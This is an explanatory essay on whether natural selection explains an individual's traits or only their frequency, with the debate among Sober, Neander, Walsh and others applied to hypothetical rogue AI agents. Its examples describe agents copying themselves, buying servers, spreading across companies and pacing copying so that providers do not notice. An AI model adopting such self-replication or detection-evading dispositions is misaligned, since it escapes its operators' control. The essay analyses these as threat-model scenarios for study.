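# Whether selection explains an individual AI agent's goals or only how common those goals are

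## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, sending messages or renting servers. A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of its developer or operator. Suppose one rogue agent keeps copying itself onto other machines, and thousands of other agents do the same. One question is why this agent has the goal of copying itself. Another is why so many agents like it have that goal.

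Natural selection is an obvious candidate for explaining why so many agents want copies of themselves. Agents that want copies make more of them, the copies want the same, and such agents soon outnumber the rest. It is much less obvious that selection also helps explain why a particular agent wants copies. Philosophers of biology have argued over the same point about organisms since 1984, when Elliott Sober denied in *The Nature of Selection* that natural selection can explain the traits of individuals. *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope* (McLoone 2022) still counted the matter among the field's ongoing debates.

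Helgeson points out in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that the question of what selection explains is conceptual, so more data would not settle it. Two biologists could agree about every birth and death in a population and still disagree about the answer. The question is also independent of how much of evolution one attributes to selection.

The philosophers in this debate write about organisms. Unless a sentence below names a source, any application of their ideas to AI agents is this report's own reasoning, and any example agent is hypothetical.

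### Weights, instances and goals

Training sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with access can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, memory and history. A thousand instances can share the same weights while one answers customers' letters and another looks for faults in software. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so it can change how every later instance behaves.

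In the opening question, "this agent" means one instance. When that instance copies itself, it starts another instance. It may pass on only its weights, or also its instructions and whatever it has written to memory.

This report uses "goal" to mean a stable disposition to steer towards an outcome. An agent that copies itself once because its instructions required it need not have copying as a goal. There is much better evidence of that goal if an agent finds a new server whenever an operator shuts the old one down, and tries a different method when the usual one fails. Saying that the agent "wants" copies is shorthand for this disposition and implies nothing about feelings.

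Two kinds of agent will serve as examples. A copy-seeking agent treats copying itself as an end. A task-bound agent pursues an assigned task and copies itself only when the task calls for it, for instance to spread a long search over ten machines. For a while, their behavior may look the same. They may even run on the same weights, since a goal in this sense can also depend on an agent's instructions or memory.

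### When copying amounts to natural selection

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two versions. In the 1978 version, individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). The 1970 version differs mainly in requiring parents to pass on their fitness, meaning their tendency to leave descendants, and not just their traits. Neither version depends on what the individuals are made of. Theorists have applied the theory to the immune system and to the spread of cultural habits, though these applications have critics.

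For copied AI agents, variation would mean that some agents are copy-seeking and others task-bound, perhaps because someone fine-tuned a few of them or gave them different instructions. Selection could not act on a million identical copies of one agent. Heredity would mean that copies tend to have the goal of the agent that made them. This is nearly automatic when the goal depends on the weights, because the weights are copied exactly, but a goal that depends on instructions is passed on only if the instructions are too. Differential reproduction would mean that agents with one goal leave more running copies than agents with the other.

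These conditions can change a population quickly. Suppose a population starts with one copy-seeking agent and one task-bound agent. Every copy-seeking agent makes one copy a day, every task-bound agent makes one copy a week, all copies keep their maker's goal, and nobody shuts any of them down. After seven days there are 128 copy-seeking agents and 2 task-bound ones, so the copy-seekers' share of the population has risen from half to about 98 per cent.

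Lewontin's conditions need some repairs, a few of which matter for agents. Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noticed that a trait can be associated both with having many offspring and with having offspring that share the trait, yet still fail to spread. For example, a population might start with ten copy-seeking agents and ten task-bound ones. Five of the copy-seekers make ten copies each, but give every copy new instructions that make it task-bound. The other five make one faithful copy each, and the task-bound agents make two faithful copies each. Copy-seekers then make more copies on average (5.5 against 2), and only copy-seekers have copy-seeking copies, but just 5 of the 75 new agents are copy-seeking. Okasha therefore requires that the parents with the most offspring be the ones whose offspring have the trait.

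The speed of reproduction matters too. Peter Godfrey-Smith describes variants that leave the same number of offspring, but some leave them sooner. The faster variant spreads even though Lewontin's conditions are not met. An agent that makes three copies of itself within an hour will spread faster than one that takes a month to make three.

Godfrey-Smith adds that a trait can satisfy the conditions by luck. If a fire destroys the data centre where most of the task-bound agents are running, copy-seekers will leave more survivors, but not because of their goal. This report therefore uses "natural selection" to mean differential survival or reproduction caused by heritable differences between members of a population. Biologists and philosophers also use the term more narrowly, for a single quantity in a mathematical model, and more broadly, for the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction.

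### Three questions about a thumb

Karen Neander, who replied to Sober in 1988 and 1995, used the opposable human thumb to separate three questions that people often confuse. The developmental question is how an individual human grows such a thumb, and the answer lies in that person's genes and growth in the womb. The persistence question is why a genetic plan for opposable thumbs lasted and spread once it existed, while rival plans died out. The creation question is how that plan first arose.

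All three questions can be asked about the rogue agent. An answer to the developmental question would describe which weights the agent runs on, how they were fine-tuned, what instructions it received and what has happened to it since it started. The persistence question is why copy-seeking agents have lasted and multiplied while task-bound ones have not, and the calculation above is an answer to it. The creation question is how any agent first became copy-seeking. Perhaps this was an unintended effect of fine-tuning, or an operator asked for a copy-seeking agent.

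Everyone in the debate accepts that selection can answer the persistence question. Neander held that it also helps answer the creation question, and she took this as an objection to Sober. Denis Walsh replied in 1998 that she was addressing a different question from Sober's. *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* (Cheng, 2025) recounts the exchange. The creation question is about a type of trait, such as opposable thumbs in general, whereas Sober's thesis is about a token, such as the thumb on one person's hand. Sober said in 2020 that he had never meant to deny that selection is creative. The disputed question is therefore whether knowing why a trait spread, or how it first arose, adds anything to the developmental explanation of why one individual has it.

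Ordinary language makes this easy to miss. "Selection explains why an agent in this population is copy-seeking" can mean either of two things, which Walsh separated by their logical form. With *P* for the population, *F* for the trait and ∃*x* for "there is at least one individual *x* such that", they are:

- Selection explains why ∃*x* (*x* is in *P* and *x* has *F*).
- ∃*x* (*x* is in *P* and selection explains why *x* has *F*).

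On the upper reading, selection explains why the population contains any copy-seeking agents. On the lower reading, there is a particular agent, and selection explains why that agent is copy-seeking. Sober accepts claims of the upper form and rejects claims of the lower form.

### Cake rather than ice cream

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out a short argument that seems to extend selection's explanatory role from populations to individuals, to show where it fails. Suppose an organism has inherited a trait from ancestors who did well because they had it. Past selection for the trait helps explain why the ancestors reproduced. Whatever helps explain why they reproduced helps explain why the organism exists. Whatever helps explain why the organism exists helps explain why it has the trait. So past selection for the trait helps explain why the organism has it.

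The argument is valid, but it proves too much. If the ancestors also did well because they had an appendix, the same steps imply that selection for the appendix helps explain why their descendant has an opposable thumb. The faulty step is the one from explaining why an individual exists to explaining why it has its traits. A rogue agent's predecessors may have survived because they were good at paying for servers without attracting notice. That helps explain why the agent exists, but not why it is copy-seeking rather than task-bound.

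Sober argued in a 1995 paper that a question about an individual's traits calls for a contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is so rather than a stated alternative. His example is a diner with a sweet tooth. The sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert and why the waiter brings him one, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream, since ice cream would have suited a sweet tooth just as well. Sober thought that selection can similarly explain why offspring exist and how many there are without explaining why they have the traits they have. Birch accepts that the example defeats the short argument. But a cause that fails to explain one contrast may still explain another, so it takes a further argument to show that selection never explains a contrast between an individual's traits.

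A contrastive question also assumes something, which Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, makes explicit by rewording an everyday case: given that Thom exists, why does he have blue eyes rather than brown? A reply that begins "If Thom had not existed" does not answer this question. For the rogue agent, the question becomes why, given that it exists, it is copy-seeking rather than task-bound. It may well be true that a task-bound predecessor would never have made this copy, but on Witteveen's account that explains why the agent exists, which the question already assumes.

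Cheng argues that much of the dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Some critics of Sober want to explain why this individual exists and has this trait, rather than there being no such state of affairs. Selection can make a difference to that, because under other pressures the individual's mother might have died young. Sober and his allies take the individual's existence as given and ask only why it has the trait. Cheng considers both questions legitimate and thinks the choice depends on the interests of whoever is asking. For someone worried about a particular rogue agent, the second question is fairly clearly the one to ask, because the agent is already running and they need to know which goal it has and why it has that one.

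### The Negative View and the Positive View

The Negative View is the thesis that natural selection never explains why a given individual has one trait rather than another. In Witteveen's formulation, this holds even when selection has favoured that trait in the individual's population, and only inheritance and development can explain why the individual has it. Sober originated the view in this form, using a comparison to a schoolroom that admits only children who can already read. Its other main defenders are Walsh, Joel Pust and Witteveen. They do not deny that selection explains how common a trait is, or that it contributes to the origin of new types of trait.

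The Positive View is the thesis that natural selection can help explain why a given individual has its traits. Its main defenders, Neander, Mohan Matthen, Bence Nanay and Jonathan Birch, give different arguments for it. Neander appeals to selection over many rounds. Matthen rejects origin essentialism, the thesis that an individual could not have had a different origin, such as different parents. Nanay points out that when resources are scarce, an organism's mother may have survived only because rivals died. Birch thinks the view's opponents use too strict a test of what is relevant to an explanation.

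The Negative View is the stronger thesis. It contains the word "never", so a single sound counterexample refutes it. Cheng thinks the familiar objections fail but rejects the view because of such a counterexample. The Positive View requires only that selection sometimes be part of the explanation, so its defenders can agree that selection does not help explain many traits of many individuals.

Birch gives a reason to care which view is right. A chameleon hatches, climbs a tree and catches a fly with its tongue. A biologist could know every step by which the embryo built that tongue and those gripping claws and still find it remarkable that the animal suits its surroundings so well. Developmental explanations account for each trait separately but seem to leave out the fit between the traits and the chameleon's surroundings. If the Negative View is true, selection cannot explain this fit either,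 because being well adapted is itself a trait of this one chameleon. The fit then appears to have no explanation. Walsh has suggested that organisms' capacity to adjust as they develop might explain it. Birch doubts this, because a human baby adjusts at least as readily as a chameleon but would not learn to catch flies with its tongue in the same tree.

Unlike the chameleon's, a rogue agent's fit to its surroundings may come from deliberate training. If the agent is good at finding spare computing power, the people who trained its model may have rewarded that skill for ordinary commercial reasons. But suppose it also spaces out its copying so that no provider notices, and nobody trained it to do that. A full record of its weights and instructions might show how it came to behave this way but leave unexplained, as with the chameleon, why the behaviour suits a rogue agent so well.

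## Children admitted to a reading room: selection as sorting

Sober's argument for the Negative View in *The Nature of Selection* starts with a room full of children who all read at third-grade level, because the school tested the applicants and admitted only those who could. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any one child does. A particular girl in the room reads that well because of her lessons, her parents and the books she had at home.

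Conversely, a researcher could fully trace how each child learned to read and still need the admission rule to explain why the room contains no weaker readers.

The same is true if a collector buys only clocks that keep good time. His standards explain why every clock he owns is accurate, but the clock in his hall is accurate because of its spring and gears, which were in place before he saw it. In Witteveen's version, Rose strongly prefers blue-eyed partners, so all her partners have had blue eyes. Thom, her current partner, had blue eyes before she noticed him and would have had them even if she had preferred brown. Witteveen credits Robert Nozick (1974) and Robert Cummins (1975) with similar observations, but Sober was the first to develop them into a detailed view of what selection explains.

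The Negative View is strongest in these cases because the individuals exist, with their traits, before anyone chooses among them. A test on Monday cannot have taught a child to read the year before. If the school had selected for swimming instead, the girl might not have been admitted, but she would still have been able to read. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, words Sober's claim in terms of this comparison, so that selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones. The comparison is easy to make here because the girl is clearly the same child under either rule.

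The case assumes that the children did not prepare for the test. If the school had announced its rule a year ahead, some parents would have taught their children to read so they would get in, and the rule would be part of the reason those children can read. But the rule would then have worked by changing how the children learned, before any sorting took place.

### From 1 per cent to 94 per cent

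An AI counterpart of the schoolroom needs agents whose goals stay fixed while their proportions change. Suppose there are a million agents, of which 10,000 are copy-seeking and 990,000 are task-bound. Each copy has the same weights, instructions and memory as the agent that made it, and so the same goal, which never changes. In every round, one in five copy-seeking agents makes one copy of itself. The task-bound agents do tasks that happen not to call for copies, and nobody shuts any agent down. The number of copy-seeking agents therefore grows by 20% each round, while the number of task-bound agents stays the same.

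The easiest way to follow the change is through the odds, meaning the number of copy-seeking agents divided by the number of task-bound ones. The odds begin at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, so that after *n* rounds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.2^{n}$$

After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38.3, to about 0.387. The copy-seekers' share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or about 28 per cent. After 40 rounds, the factor is about 1,470, the odds are nearly 15 to 1, and the share is about 94 per cent.

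The population has gone from almost entirely task-bound to almost entirely copy-seeking, though no agent has changed its goal. No new goal has appeared either, as one might under cumulative selection, where earlier rounds change what later rounds are likely to produce. An agent picked at random after round 40 is likely to be a copy-seeker, but this doesn't explain how it came to have that goal, just as a child's presence in Sober's room is good evidence that the child can read but doesn't explain how the child learned.

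Shutdowns alone could produce exactly the same shares. Suppose the companies that rent out the servers block all copying. The copy-seeking agents still seek copies, so they keep themselves running to try again later. The task-bound agents do nothing to stay running once their work is over, and in each round the companies shut down one in six of them. Removing a sixth of the task-bound agents multiplies the odds by 1.2, just as adding a fifth to the copy-seekers did. After 40 rounds, the original 10,000 copy-seekers and about 670 task-bound agents are still running, so the copy-seekers' share is again 94 per cent.

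This second population closely resembles Sober's room. All 10,000 copy-seekers were already seeking copies on the first day, for whatever reason. Shutting down 989,000 other agents explains why nearly all the remaining agents are copy-seekers, but not why any of the 10,000 wants copies. Each of them would have wanted copies even if the companies had shut down no agents.

### Sorting and transmission in the Price equation

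A formula that George Price published in 1970 separates the part of a population's change that comes from sorting from the part that comes from everything else. To apply it to the first population, in which agents copy themselves, give every agent a number *z*, which is 1 if the agent is copy-seeking and 0 if it is task-bound. The average of *z*, written $\bar{z}$, is then the copy-seekers' share. An agent's fitness, *w*, is the number of agents it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it is still running. Fitness is 1 for each task-bound agent and averages 1.2 for the copy-seekers. The Price equation is:

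$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

This is the usual form, which appears in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), with both sides divided by mean fitness. Its parts are:

- $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the copy-seekers' share over one round.
- $\bar{w}$ is mean fitness, the average number of agents that an agent leaves.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive when copy-seekers leave more agents than others do.
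- $\Delta z$ is the difference between an agent's own *z* and the average *z* of the agents it leaves, and $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of that difference multiplied by fitness.

In round one, mean fitness is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.2, or 1.002. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.01 × 1.2, or 0.012, because task-bound agents contribute nothing to it. Subtracting 1.002 × 0.01 leaves a covariance of 0.00198, and dividing by 1.002 barely changes that figure. The last term is zero because every agent produces only agents with its own goal. The share therefore rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and the covariance term accounts for all of the rise. *The Price Equation Program* shows that this holds whenever the values do not change in transmission.

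The covariance also shows why the takeover looks slow at first. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals the difference in fitness (here 0.2) multiplied by the share of agents with the trait and by the share without it. The fitness difference stays the same throughout, but the trait's share grows by only 0.2 percentage points in the first round, about 4.5 points in a round that starts with equal numbers, and about 1 point in the round after round 40, when few task-bound agents remain.

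Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains the two terms without using covariance. The first is the change from some members of the earlier population contributing more to the later one than others do. The second is the change from what they contribute being different from what they were. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* calls these selection and transmission, with transmission covering everything that is not selection.

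Frank adds that the two populations can be any two sets, not just parents and offspring, provided that each member of the later one can be traced to the earlier one. The equation therefore applies to the schoolroom. Suppose 100 children apply and 30 can read at third-grade level. The school could fill a room with good readers by admitting only those 30, or by admitting all 100 and teaching the other 70. The table compares these two policies with round one of the copying agents and with the population from Okasha's objection to Lewontin, in which half of the copy-seekers give their many copies new, task-bound instructions.

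| Case | Share with the trait, before and after | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| School admits only good readers | 30% to 100% | +0.70 | 0 |
| School admits everyone and teaches the rest | 30% to 100% | 0 | +0.70 |
| Copying agents, round one | 1% to 1.2% | +0.00198 | 0 |
| Copy-seekers whose copies mostly get new instructions | 50% to 6.7% | +0.23 | −0.67 |

The last row shows why Frank insists on an unusual definition. He groups the members of the later population by what their ancestors were like, regardless of what they are like themselves. Copy-seekers were half of the original population and made 55 of the 75 new agents, or 73 per cent, which gives the selection term of +0.23. But 50 of those 55 copies, two thirds of all the new agents, came out task-bound, which gives the transmission term of −0.67. The copy-seekers' goal therefore nearly vanished, even though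 selection strongly favoured them.

Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes, call the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and complain that people mistake it for a model of the system they are studying. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, and believes he was the first to call it one, but thinks it is useful because it separates selection from the rest. Both sides are partly right. The figure of 0.00198 is not evidence that selection took place, because it only rearranges numbers the example assumed. The equation also cannot predict round 40 from round one without assuming that the advantage stays at 1.2. Real agents would probably run short of money or servers well before then, and the advantage might shrink or grow.

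The equation also does not settle whether selection explains an individual agent's goals. It takes each agent's *z* as given, and no term explains why that value is 1 rather than 0. This is consistent with the Negative View but does not prove it, because a formula for averages would omit the causes of individual goals whatever those causes were.

### Is selection a cause or a summary?

A covariance does not show what causes what. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) lists three possibilities: high values of the trait cause high fitness, high fitness causes high values of the trait, or a third factor causes both. If the copy-seeking agents multiplied faster only because someone gave them bigger budgets, the covariance would still be 0.00198. Causal information has to come from outside the equation. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* mentions that Otsuka and Okasha have added it using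 Judea Pearl's methods for working out what would happen under an intervention.

Even if wanting copies causes agents to make more of them, philosophers still disagree about whether selection is itself a cause. In *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, Millstein separates the question of whether selection happens to populations or to organisms from the question of whether it is a causal process or only a statistical summary of lower-level events. She had argued in 2006 that it is a causal process at the level of the population. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew had defended the statistical reading in 2002. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen restate that reading in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (2017), where they argue that models of selection explain, predict and measure changes in a population's make-up without identifying the causes of those changes.

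A complete log of the 40 rounds of copying would include events such as one agent finding an unused server and starting a copy there, and another spending the day sorting invoices. On the statistical reading, the logged events already include every cause. The figure of 1.2 summarises them, so listing selection as a further cause would count the same events twice.

A defender of the causal reading can reply that the log of what the copy-seekers did does not determine how their share changes. If the task-bound agents had also multiplied by 1.2 each round, every entry about a copy-seeker could have been the same, but the copy-seekers' share would have stayed at 1 per cent. The change depends on a difference between the two groups, which is a fact about the population.

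This reply is less convincing when the two groups never affect each other. If the copy-seekers and the task-bound agents run on different continents, the difference between their growth rates looks like an observer's comparison, and it is hard to see what it could act on. The causal reading is more natural when servers are scarce, because each copy a copy-seeker starts then takes a place a task-bound agent might have used.

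On the causal reading, selection explains the 94 per cent because a process that favoured copy-seekers produced that share, much as a school's admissions policy produces a room of good readers. On the statistical reading, selection explains it the way death rates explain how many claims a life insurer pays in a year. The rates may account for the total very accurately, but they do not cause any of the deaths. Selection explains the frequency on both readings, so this half of Sober's position does not depend on which is right.

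On the statistical reading, selection is a summary of what millions of agents did, so it cannot have caused one of them to want copies. This settles the other half in Sober's favour only if every explanation of an individual's trait must cite a cause. Sober himself reached the Negative View without the statistical reading, since he treated selection as a force acting on populations, while Walsh and Matthen share the statistical reading but disagree about the Negative View.

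### The children were there first

The obvious objection to all these comparisons is that the school admitted children who already existed and could already read. Natural selection usually works through reproduction, so new organisms come into existence during the process. Witteveen draws the same contrast using Rose, who chooses among people who existed before she chose.

The two populations of agents differ on this point, though the share of copy-seekers is the same in both in every round. Where companies blocked copying and shut agents down, every copy-seeker left after round 40 had been there from the start. Where agents copied themselves, there were about 14.7 million copy-seekers by then, of which at most 10,000 had existed at the start. The rest received their goal from the agent that made them. The transmission term is zero in both populations, in the first because there was no copying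 and in the second because all the copying was faithful.

Unlike the girl taking the reading test, a copy-seeking agent that started in round 30 did not exist before the selection process began. The event that created it and gave it its goal was part of that process. If task-bound agents had multiplied instead, its server might now be running a task-bound agent. Sober's schoolroom example does not help us decide whether that would be the same agent with a different goal or a different agent.

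## A lottery machine that keeps its hits: selection over many rounds

In the schoolroom and both populations of agents, selection only sorted what was already there. Hugo de Vries, an early geneticist, thought selection could never do more. In 1906 he called it "only a sieve, and not a force of nature", since some other process has to produce a change before selection can keep it or discard it. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter that quotes de Vries, rejects the conclusion that selection answers only Neander's persistence question and that mutation alone answers her creation question.

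Neander rejected it too. Her argument depends on cumulative selection, in which earlier rounds of variation and selection change what later rounds are likely to produce. The 40 rounds of copying in the last section were not cumulative in this sense.

### Seven balls out of thirty

In *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995), Neander compares two ways of playing a lottery. To win, a player needs seven balls, drawn from balls numbered 1 to 30, to match a given sequence in order. One machine throws all seven balls back after every failed try. The other keeps any matching ball in its hole and refills only the remaining holes.

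The machine that starts over on each try almost never wins. If each hole has an independent 1-in-30 chance of getting the right ball, the chance of seven right balls at once is 1 in 30^7, or 1 in 21,870,000,000. At one try a second, the average wait would be nearly 700 years. If the machine cannot draw the same ball twice in one try, the odds improve to 1 in (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24), or 1 in 10,260,432,000. An online copy of Neander's paper gives the odds as 1 in 656,100,000,000, or 1 in 30^8, which would be right for eight balls, but the error doesn't affect her argument.

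The machine that keeps its matches needs about 77 tries, a little over a minute at the same speed. With seven holes still wrong, it gets a new match about once in every 30/7 tries. With six wrong, it takes about 30/6 tries, and so on down to the last hole, which takes 30 tries on its own. Adding these waits gives:

$$30\left(\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx 78$$

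The exact figure is slightly lower, about 77 tries, because two holes sometimes get the right ball in the same try. This still assumes an independent 1-in-30 draw for every hole. With real balls the wait would be somewhat shorter, because the balls already in place are no longer in the drum.

The gap widens quickly as the sequence gets longer. With an eighth ball, the machine that doesn't keep its hits would take 30 times as long, while the one that does would need fewer than four extra tries. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works out the general case and applies it to an older example from Richard Dawkins, in which a lock with 23 lettered wheels must spell out a line from *Hamlet*. At one guess a second, blind guessing would take about 10^25 years, while a lock that keeps its correct letters would take about ten minutes. Adding more locks does little to help blind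 guessing. A billion locks making a billion guesses each could be expected to find a sequence of only about 12 letters.

Neander's machine keeps a correct ball in any hole, regardless of what is in the others. Arthur illustrates a stricter rule with a word puzzle. The task is to turn HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every step must be an English word: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. In biology, a valid word corresponds to an organism that can survive. In the worst case, only one order of steps works. If the seven holes must be filled correctly from left to right, the average wait rises from 77 tries to 204, still far fewer than 21.87 billion.

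Unlike evolution, the machine also has a winning sequence to compare its balls with. Arthur stresses that neither he, Dawkins nor Neander thinks evolution searches for a target. The lottery is a way of asking how long it would take to reach something complicated, such as an eye, from a simple beginning. In nature, a change is kept, like a ball staying in its hole, if it helps its bearer survive or reproduce at the time.

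### Why many rounds are not enough

Neander distinguishes cumulative selection from what she calls a progressive sieve. Such a sieve could be a tall cylinder with a series of meshes, each finer than the one above. If someone pours in beads of many sizes, only the smallest reach the bottom. Those beads have gone through many rounds of selection, but the finest mesh alone would have let through the same ones.

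A server company could treat agents the same way. Suppose it shuts down every agent that sends more than 1,000 messages a day, then every agent that sends more than 100, then every agent that sends more than 10. If no agent changes how many messages it sends between rounds, the survivors are the agents that never sent more than 10 a day, and the company could have found them in a single round.

Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. A thing's features must vary randomly over time, some states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be so great that it destroys earlier gains. The beads don't meet these conditions because they never change size. Arthur argues that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are a special case of his own.

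The lottery machine can show why too much variation is a problem. Suppose it also redraws each correct ball with a probability of one in ten at every try. The average wait then rises from 77 tries to about 28,000, because the machine keeps losing matches before it can complete the set. At some level of loss, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search becomes no better than random.

The 28,000 figure is for a single machine, and a population can usually tolerate more loss. If a copy-seeking agent garbles the instructions of one copy in ten, the other nine can multiply and make up for the loss. But if it garbles nearly all of them, as in the population from Okasha's objection, most of its copies lose the goal and no later change can build on that goal.

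### One hundred organisms and a mutation that needs a partner

Neander's biological version of the lottery has a population of 100 organisms and two mutations. The later mutation is useful only to an organism that already has the earlier one. If only one organism has the earlier mutation, the later one has a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in that organism. If selection has spread the earlier mutation to all 100, the later one is certain to occur in an organism that has it.

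In the agent version, copy-seeking comes first and a disposition to earn money for computing power comes second. A company has room for exactly 100 agents, of which one is copy-seeking and 99 are task-bound. Once a month, a stray line in the memory of one randomly chosen agent gives it a lasting disposition to earn money and spend it on computing power. A task-bound agent might then finish its work faster, but it would make no more copies than its task required. A copy-seeker could use the money to outbid other agents for servers and fill them with copies of itself.

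The chance that the stray line reaches a copy-seeker equals the copy-seekers' share of the population. The average wait for an agent with both dispositions is 100 months with one copy-seeker, two months with 50, and one month with 100. The spread of copy-seeking therefore makes the next accident more likely to produce such an agent, though it does not make accidents more frequent.

The chance depends on the number of copy-seekers, and their share matters here only because the population has a fixed size. In both of the last section's populations of agents, copy-seekers reached 94 per cent after 40 rounds, though their numbers differed. Suppose that each copy-seeker had a one-in-a-million chance per round of also becoming disposed to earn money. Over the 40 rounds, we would expect about 73 such changes in the population where agents copied themselves. We would expect only 0.4, so probably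 none, in the population where companies blocked copying and shut down task-bound agents.

De Vries's sieve fairly describes the second case. Removing 989,000 task-bound agents did nothing to help the remaining copy-seekers acquire another goal. Where servers are scarce, however, removing one agent also makes room for a new copy of another, and a useful accident could happen in that copy too. So selection can contribute to the origin of something new without causing any mutation.

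### From how a combination arose to why one agent has it

Neander concluded that selection helps explain how complex traits arise, and therefore also why individuals have them. Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, explains Neander's reasoning using a simple organism that acquires three mutations in turn. The same reasoning applies to an agent with two dispositions.

Suppose an investigator asks why a particular agent both seeks copies and earns money to pay for them. She could begin with its weights, instructions and memory. A fuller answer would add that it received these from the agent that made it, and would trace them back to the first ancestor with both dispositions, agent 62. Agent 62 had both because a stray line about earning money happened to reach an agent that was already seeking copies. That accident was likely only because selection had made copy-seekers common,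 so Neander would include selection among the causes of the present agent's goals.

Buller accepts that selection made the combination more likely to arise somewhere, but denies that it made it more likely to arise in agent 62. When there was one copy-seeker, it had a 1-in-100 chance of receiving the next stray line. Once there were 100 copy-seekers, each of them, including agent 62, had the same 1-in-100 chance. Selection increased the number of agents that could complete the combination but did not improve any one agent's chances. Neander's argument requires that selection count as a cause because it makes an outcome more likely. By that standard, selection did not cause agent 62 to have both dispositions.

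A competition works the same way if each ticket has its own one-in-a-million chance of a prize. Selling two million tickets instead of 2,000 makes it much more likely that somebody will win, but it doesn't improve the chances of a woman who bought one ticket. If she wins, the number of other tickets sold is not part of the reason.

Neander could answer by following a server instead of an agent. Before copy-seeking spread, a randomly chosen server had a 1-in-100 chance of running the copy-seeker, and the next stray line had a 1-in-100 chance of reaching that server. The chance that both dispositions would come together there was 1 in 10,000. Once all 100 agents were copy-seeking, it was 1 in 100, so selection made the combination a hundred times more likely on that server. But Buller's claim is about an agent, and the server may not run the same agent in both histories. Buller's reply therefore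 assumes that agent 62 could not have been the copy of a task-bound agent, which the next section examines.

Buller applies the same argument to every earlier step. Neander might say that selection explains why agent 62's maker was copy-seeking, but that maker got the goal from its own maker, and so on back to the first copy-seeker. Selection never changed the goal an agent received.

### What Sober and Walsh concede

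In his reply to Neander, also from 1995, Sober agrees that cumulative selection is the basic way random variation produces adaptations, as Arthur notes. But he objects, as does Walsh on Helgeson's account, to the inference that selection therefore explains an individual's traits. On this view, selection may explain why this agent, with both dispositions, exists rather than another agent without them, but not why this agent has both rather than lacking one.

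In a 1998 paper, Walsh tested this by asking whether a change in selection alone would have changed an individual's genes, and he thought it would not. Neander had hoped that complex traits would be an exception, since they depend on many genes that came together over a long history. But Birch reports that Walsh argued Sober's reasoning applies to traits with many genes as well as to traits with one. This seems right if inheritance explains each part. If an agent got its copy-seeking from its maker's instructions and its interest in money from a stray line in memory, those two facts together explain why it has both.

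According to Witteveen, later discussion showed that the case for the Positive View depends on whether an individual could have had different parents, and does not need many rounds of selection or traits with several parts. If that is right, Neander's lottery cannot settle the dispute about individuals. Defenders of the Positive View would need to show that this agent might have had a task-bound maker, and running 40 or more rounds of selection would not help them show it.

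The lottery may still make her conclusion look easier than it is, because it involves one machine that lasts from the first try to the last. This machine has seven correct balls rather than two because it has had 77 tries and kept its matches. That is a good cumulative explanation of one particular machine's state, but it describes what happened to the machine over time, so in this debate it counts as a developmental explanation. A population of organisms builds up its matches across parents and offspring, and no organism lives through the whole process.

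Arthur makes this feature of the lottery central. His version works with a population of one, and he counts training a neural network, the kind of program most AI models are, as an example of cumulative selection. A training algorithm measures the network's errors on a random sample of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Weights that produce large errors change quickly, while weights that work well tend to change little. Arthur says he doesn't need to decide between Sober and Neander, though he favours Neander.

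His example shows how a cumulative process could explain why a particular network has its weights. But it does not help Neander much, because training a single network involves no differences in survival or reproduction between members of a population, so it is not natural selection in the sense used here. The search is also not blind like Neander's lottery, because the algorithm calculates which small changes would reduce the error.

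### How a combination of goals could build up

These replies don't refute Neander's account of origins, and it could apply to agents. Suppose some rogue agents want to be copied, earn money for servers, spread their copies across several companies, and keep each copy's activity low enough to escape notice. Suppose each of these four dispositions appears by accident in one copy out of 1,000. All four would then appear together by accident in about one copy in a trillion. But if each disposition spread before the next one appeared, getting all four would take only about 4,000 copies, plus those needed for each disposition to spread. Selection could then explain why any agents have all four.

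Repeated selection requires new variation between rounds. A million perfect copies of a copy-seeking agent are no closer to earning money than the original was. The variation could come from further fine-tuning, notes that build up in memory, or agents editing the instructions they give to their copies.

Each step must also help when it appears, just as every step in a word ladder from HEAD to TAIL must be a word. Copy-seeking might not help on its own. If copy-seekers start more copies than they can pay for and the server companies shut them all down within a week, none will be left when the disposition to earn money appears. The opposite order might work better. An agent that pays its own bills could outlast other agents even if it had no interest in copies, giving copy-seeking more time to arise in it or in a copy made for some task.

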